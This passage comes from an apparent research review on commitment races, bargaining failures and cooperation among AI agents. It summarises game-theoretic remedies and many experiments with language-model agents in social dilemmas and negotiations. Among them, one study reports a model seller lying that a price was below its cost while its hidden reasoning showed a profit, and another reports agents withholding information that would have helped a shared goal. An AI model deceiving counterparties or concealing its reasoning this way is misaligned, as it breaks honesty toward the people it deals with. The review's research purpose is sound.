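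Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that under such conditions this is the only equilibrium, so the agents have no better one to choose. As commitments become more reliable, the agents clash more often, until they clash nearly every time. The result depends on an agent having nothing to lose by clashing with a rival that has already claimed everything. If yielding always left it something, as in the game of Chicken, it would have a reason to hold back. In a later version of the model, the agents always agree after a wasteful delay because their commitments wear off, though commitments written into software might not.

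Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called the pressure to commit before a rival does "the commitment races problem". Agents in such a race may commit before thinking much about what to demand. Clifton treats incompatible commitments as the main way miscoordination could cause a catastrophe. He argues that better tools for disclosure or commitment can't fully solve the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others have committed to.

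DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes this process in more detail. Two agents with no private information about their willingness or ability to fight bargain in two phases. In the first, each can restrict the programs it might later use to bargain, open or close channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. This phase ends when each has chosen a single program and both know the choices. The programs then exchange demands and plans for what to do if talks fail. They may agree, or they may lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent and 70 per cent, in which case each carries out its plan.

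An agent that knows its rival's goal can still rationally demand too much, because it may not know the least the rival will accept. Suppose the studio's agent knows that its rival wants as many of the ten hours as possible. It is sure that the rival would accept five hours, and 80 per cent sure that it would accept three. Demanding seven hours is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 hours on average, which is better than a certain five. But if the rival has committed to accept no less than five, the two agents clash.

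An agent might even choose to know less. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Until she can, Bob might commit to a high demand, which would benefit him only if his commitment could influence her. She can try to remove his incentive by blocking the channel through which she would learn of his commitment, but this is dangerous because Bob may do the same.

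DiGiovanni's model lists possible moves but does not estimate how often agents would clash. It allows the demands of 50 and 70 per cent because he does not assume that agents predict each other correctly. That seems right for two agents that meet once and can commit before they talk. It is less convincing for agents that deal with many others, since they could learn what others usually demand, as Roth and Schoumaker's players did. The model leaves out such reputations because only two agents interact at a time.

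### Making a clash less likely or less costly

Schelling's remedy was a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both sides, so each expects the other to choose it. Isoni et al. (2019) describe games in which the players rank the equilibria differently and nothing in the payoffs distinguishes one equilibrium from another. Labels that both players notice can still distinguish them. On the cluster, five hours each stands out because the numbers are equal. But if the files show that an hour is worth four times as much to one agent as to the other, a division that gives both agents equal benefit also stands out. Focal points also depend on a common background, which agents built by different developers may lack.

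Clifton mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose the drug company's agent thinks five hours each is fair, while the studio's agent sincerely thinks it deserves six. The drug company's agent accepts the studio's demand with probability 0.8. The studio's agent then expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 hours, slightly less than the five it would get from an even split, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The drug company's agent accepts larger demands even less often, to discourage those too. The two honest agents reach a deal 80 per cent of the time, which is better than never, but they waste the night the other 20 per cent.

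Agents could also agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. Clifton describes layers of commitments, in which agents with incompatible demands move to a further round of bargaining, and then to another if they clash again. DiGiovanni calls this conditional renegotiation. However, having this fallback can encourage agents to take more risks.

In Chicken, suppose that when both agents insist, a long renegotiation leaves each with half a point instead of nothing. Because a clash is now less harmful, insisting is better whenever the other agent yields with probability above one fifth, down from one third without renegotiation. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent now insists 80 per cent of the time, so they clash in 64 per cent of cases. Each averages 1.4 points, compared with 1.67 without renegotiation.

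The companies could avoid this by changing what their agents want. Suppose both companies build their agents to value a clash followed by renegotiation at 0, as if the accounts had been suspended. The agents then face the same choice as in the original game and should insist just as often. When they clash, the companies still get the half point.

| What happens after a clash | How often the agents clash | Average for each company |
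|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 44% | 1.67 |
| Renegotiation worth 0.5, which the agents count as 0.5 | 64% | 1.40 |
| Renegotiation worth 0.5, which the agents count as 0 | 44% | 1.89 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change of this last kind a safe Pareto improvement. If the agents play the new game as they would have played the old one, each company ends up at least as well off as before, whatever that play would have been. The companies don't have to agree on who should yield or predict whether the agents will clash, which is an advantage because prediction fails in this problem.

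A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose the studio's agent threatens to delete the drug company's results, which are worth 10 points, unless it gets two extra hours worth a point each. The drug company's agent gives in 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise the studio's agent carries out the threat. The company loses 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points on average. The company could instead build its agent to respond to threats against a file of random numbers as it would to threats against the results. If the studio's agent threatens that file, it gets its two hours just as often, and the company loses only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average.

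The studio's agent gains the same whichever target it threatens, so it has no particular reason to switch from the results to the random numbers. The drug company could give it a reason by making its own agent slightly quicker to give in when the random numbers are threatened, but that would also make threats more profitable. A studio whose agent truly wanted to harm its competitor would keep threatening the results.

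Both schemes require commitments that each company can trust. In the last row of the table, a company that secretly built an agent that always insists would average 2 points instead of 1.89 if the other company's agent kept to its original odds. The honest company would drop to 0.67. Each company therefore has to be able to check the other's agent, and Clifton says that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose.

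The companies must also choose the fallback. If one possible renegotiation gives the studio 2 points and the drug company 1, and another does the reverse, each company will prefer the one that gives it 2. If they failed to agree, they would be no worse off than before, unless they took so long that their agents had already committed. To make rash commitments less likely, Clifton suggests writing instructions for an AI's human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage.

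## What language-model agents do when payoffs are known

The studio and the drug company could already let language models act for them on the cluster, with prompts that state what each outcome is worth. Researchers have run thousands of games with models prompted this way, usually with every player's payoffs in the rules. Many models depart from two predictions about agents that maximise the payoffs in their prompts. The incentive view predicts that such agents would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and the bargaining view predicts that they would close a deal whenever one suited both sides.

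### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 3,950 games about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability stated in the rules. All players can see each other's contributions.

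An equal share of the target is 20 units. When the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, everyone is worse off if they all pay that share, because each player keeps 20 units instead of the 36 they would average if nobody contributed. When the risk is above 50 per cent, the group does better by reaching the target. In groups of six copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and the money was lost.

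When the researchers asked in separate calls which plan paid more, several of the models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions hardly changed. The models also didn't adapt to their partners. In some games, the five other players were scripted either to never contribute or to always give the maximum. Contributing nothing was the best choice in both cases, because the group would fail in the first and succeed in the second whatever the model gave, but no model consistently did so.

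This is poor evidence for the misunderstanding view, because the models' cooperation didn't come from learning anything about each other. It also shows that agents can all end up worse off without any hostility. At low risk, every player in these groups gave up money they would have kept if nobody had contributed.

Some models contribute almost nothing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports how often agents cooperated in a contribution game when all the agents in a group ran on the same model and couldn't communicate. The rate was 100 per cent for Claude, 99.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 96 per cent for Gemini, but 64 per cent for DeepSeek, 16 per cent for Grok and zero for Qwen. Claude's agents contributed an average of only 10 of their 20 tokens despite cooperating every time, since the rates don't measure how much agents gave.

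Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, also found large differences in behaviour. They placed copies of nine open-weight models in a network of 625 players, each of whom repeatedly played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. An agent got 7 points for cooperating with a cooperator, 10 for defecting against one, and nothing if its neighbour defected. Llama 4, which behaved most like people in the same experiment, cooperated 29 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Altered versions of some models cooperated at different rates from the originals. The payoffs were the same throughout, so an agent that knew only its rival's payoffs would have struggled to predict what the rival would do.

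### Do models trained to reason cooperate less?

A model trained to reason might work out that it would earn more by defecting. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and its members shared it equally, so with all seven in one fund, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed. Agents could choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. An agent could spend one token on punishment to remove three from the target. The prompt included these rules but gave the agents no goal.

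If everyone contributed everything, each agent would get 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributed, each would get 40. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
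| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than all four of the conventional models, which supports the paper's claim that they free-ride more. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what the title suggests. At high effort it also earned the least. Without punishment, contributions of 12.6 tokens would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, so these agents seem to have lost about ten tokens a round by punishing each other, even though they knew exactly what punishment cost. That loss is better evidence about costly conflict than their contributions are.

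o1-mini and Llama also differ in their companies' training methods. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) makes a somewhat closer comparison by pairing standard models with related models that reason before answering. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated more than DeepSeek V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as much with reasoning as without it.

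de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted counterparts. The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 702 runs each. Before the first round, the researchers told each model whether its counterpart had a cooperative reputation, and after every round they showed it a picture of the counterpart's face. Even these faces changed how often the older models cooperated. The newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on the counterpart's reputation and moves.

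The newer models also cooperated almost every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The older models were less consistent, so the newer generation seems better at telling games apart. In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected.

These results are consistent with some reasoning models being more sensitive to payoffs. That sensitivity leads to cooperation in the harmony game but to defection in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models more or less cooperative.

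### Bargaining with private values

In bargaining, agents don't have to give anything up for the others' benefit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas and the odds of each level of demand.

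The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium of the same game. This delay lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how patient the parties were. The equilibrium already allows for the seller's ignorance, so private information alone doesn't explain why the agents were so slow. Part of the problem was competence, at least among the weakest models, which accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, whereas the strongest models never accepted such contracts.

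Liang and Xu's main comparisons all keep the buyer's information private, so they can't show how much knowing it would have helped. A conversation from another experiment shows how secrecy can spoil a deal. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 was negotiating with a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued the item at 26.6, and each knew only its own figure. The seller told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated in its written reasoning, which the buyer couldn't see, that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer eventually offered 26, but the seller refused that too, and both got nothing. If the buyer had known the seller's cost, the false claim would have been useless.

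### When agents see each other's values

That conversation comes from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies that vary only what agents know about each other's payoffs. It covers ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in games between copies of one model. The prompts told agents to maximise their own gains. In the "least" condition, agents knew only their own values. In the "coarse" condition, they also received partial information, such as which goods the other side preferred or whether a profitable price existed. In the "full" condition, they saw the other side's exact values.

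Each model played three kinds of game. In the first, two agents swapped goods in 90 markets per condition. In the second, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of one item, with 30 negotiations for each combination of condition and message limit. In the third, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price in an auction, in 30 markets per condition. The table shows some of the larger changes and one small one.

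| Game and measure | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping goods: share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping goods: share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| One item: share of talks that ended in a deal | GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93.3% |
| One item: share of talks that ended in a deal | Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% |
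| Auction: share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction: share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction: share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The results from single-item negotiations fit the bargaining view best. With full information, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 made more deals, but on very unequal terms. When the rules allowed one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3 per cent of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4 per cent if the buyer did. Fearon's simplest model predicts this advantage for whoever makes the offer. Erdogan and colleagues count uneven agreements as worse outcomes, which is reasonable if the aim is a fair market. By the definition of costly conflict, though, even a lopsided deal counts as a success, unlike a failed negotiation.

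In the auction, full information led to worse results for nine of the ten models. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 50 while the seller asks for 70, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both at any price between 40 and 80. With full information, every model asked for more above its cost as a seller, and all but one bid further below their values as buyers. The bids and asks still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but in many pairs the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

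This is the kind of miscoordination that can occur in the game of Chicken. Each agent knew the other side's value, and therefore how much it could try to claim, but not how much the other would claim at the same moment. The agents could not talk or revise their prices. Most of the damage occurred in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because both sides had more room to claim too much.

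When agents swapped goods, knowing each other's exact values helped them find good trades, but it also helped each agent find trades that benefited itself at the other's expense. With two kinds of goods, a ranking was often enough to find a good trade, so GPT-6 Sol had little to gain from exact values. In the markets that gave the second agent more scope to enrich itself, full information raised that agent's gain by 11.1 points and cut the first agent's by 22.5. The total gain fell, but that is not necessarily a sign of costly conflict, since one agent prefers this outcome. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were much harder to find, and exact values raised the total gains of nine of the ten models.

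The effect of information also depends on who receives it. In one test with four models, a third copy of the model mediated between two agents. It was told to maximise their combined gains and proposed a trade that they could accept or reject. The mediator did best when it knew all the exact values, and came close to the maximum. When the two agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with only a ranking of each other's preferences than with the exact values.

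In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran a second direct test, in which copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. They gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, the two agents' combined score rose from 1.096 when neither knew the other's priorities to 1.148 when both did.

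The share of negotiations that failed hardly changed, at 13 and 14 per cent. In the study's second experiment, the shares for the same two conditions were 5 and 13 per cent. Neither experiment showed that knowing each other's priorities made agreement more likely. When only the seller had the information, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. In its reasoning, the seller often identified what the buyer wanted, but it then conceded this without getting enough in return. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also finds that the usefulness of information depends on the agent receiving it. Facts about the other side helped GPT-5 to a limited extent, but didn't help GPT-4o-mini.

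### How much depends on the prompt

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) concludes that agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. In one of its games, two agents based on Gemini Pro bid for a resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5 after subtracting their bids. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each but earn 0.9. Each agent then has a strong incentive to cheat, because it could earn about 1.2 by alone raising its bid to 0.35.

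When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the equilibrium. In the version where they cooperated, the prompt explained that both would gain from lower bids and told them to aim for low bids, match an opponent's low bid and punish an opponent who exploited them. The paper's graph shows three runs that ended near the best joint result. This is evidence that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy when the prompt supplies it. The agents also hadn't seen each other's payoffs, and they tended to assume that the other's were like their own.

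Huynh and Pham's team separated the effects of wording more carefully in the collective-risk game. They had originally told the models that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. With more neutral wording, most models still contributed when there was no risk. Adding that only the player's own cash mattered reduced these contributions for most models. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk, as a payoff-maximising group would.

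A prompt can also change who gets the better deal. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience that the prompts assigned to the two sides accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how they divided the gains. This agrees with Rubinstein's prediction that the more patient side gets a larger share. But a company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is, so an agent that reads its rival's instructions may learn a negotiating position rather than what the rival's owner wants.

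Language-model agents can also respond to changes that should make no difference. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with all the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, running 40 games per setting. The models' cooperation varied with the multiplier, even though rescaling the payoffs leaves a player's goal unchanged. The choice between English and Vietnamese sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

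In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in one social dilemma depended on how many past rounds it could see. When it answered without explicit reasoning, it cooperated 100 per cent of the time with no history, 0.2 per cent with one round, 99.3 per cent with three and 0 per cent with five. This behaviour is hard to describe as the pursuit of any stable goal.

### Are the payoffs in the prompt the agent's goals?

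People in economics experiments usually take home the money they earn. A language model doesn't, and stating payoffs in a prompt may not change what its training has led it to favour. A model that contributes when there is no risk may be acting on a preference for helpfulness or fairness that isn't in the payoff table. If so, two such models in a "Prisoner's Dilemma" aren't playing one, and their cooperation doesn't count against the incentive view. Or the model may have no such preference and be repeating a pattern from its training data.

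Agents can also be less cooperative than their instructions call for. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that each needed information held by others and could share their own without losing anything. The prompts gave every agent the same goal, to maximise the group's success, and every agent knew the goal was shared. Some of the eight models still withheld useful information, although they gained nothing by doing so.

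Another problem is that descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games are common in the text that models learn from. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more when a public goods game had no fixed end, but didn't defect in a round that the prompt identified as the last. He suggests that the models recall how people play that type of game instead of reasoning through the specific game. His paper is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, and some of de Melo's newer models systematically defected in the last round, which suggests that not all models do this.

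Most of the studies of social dilemmas used models that are older or smaller than the best available. Erdogan and colleagues tested much newer ones, but at a low reasoning setting, and their error estimates don't include how much a model's answers vary when it replays the same market. Agents in their games could refuse to trade, but they couldn't damage a rival or grow stronger after signing an agreement.

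A better test would use agents whose goals came from training instead of a prompt, and would check those goals against the agents' choices outside the game. Pairs of agents with opposed goals would divide something they both wanted, with the option of destroying part of it to get the rest. The first two conditions would differ only in whether the agents saw each other's goals and knew that both had seen them. Further conditions would let one agent grow stronger, with and without binding agreements, much as Quek did with human players.

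If the misunderstanding view is right, the agents' goals should move closer together once they see each other's. On the bargaining view, the goals would stay the same but the destruction would stop. On the incentive view, the destruction would continue where one agent was about to become much stronger and agreements weren't binding, and would mostly stop where agreements were binding.
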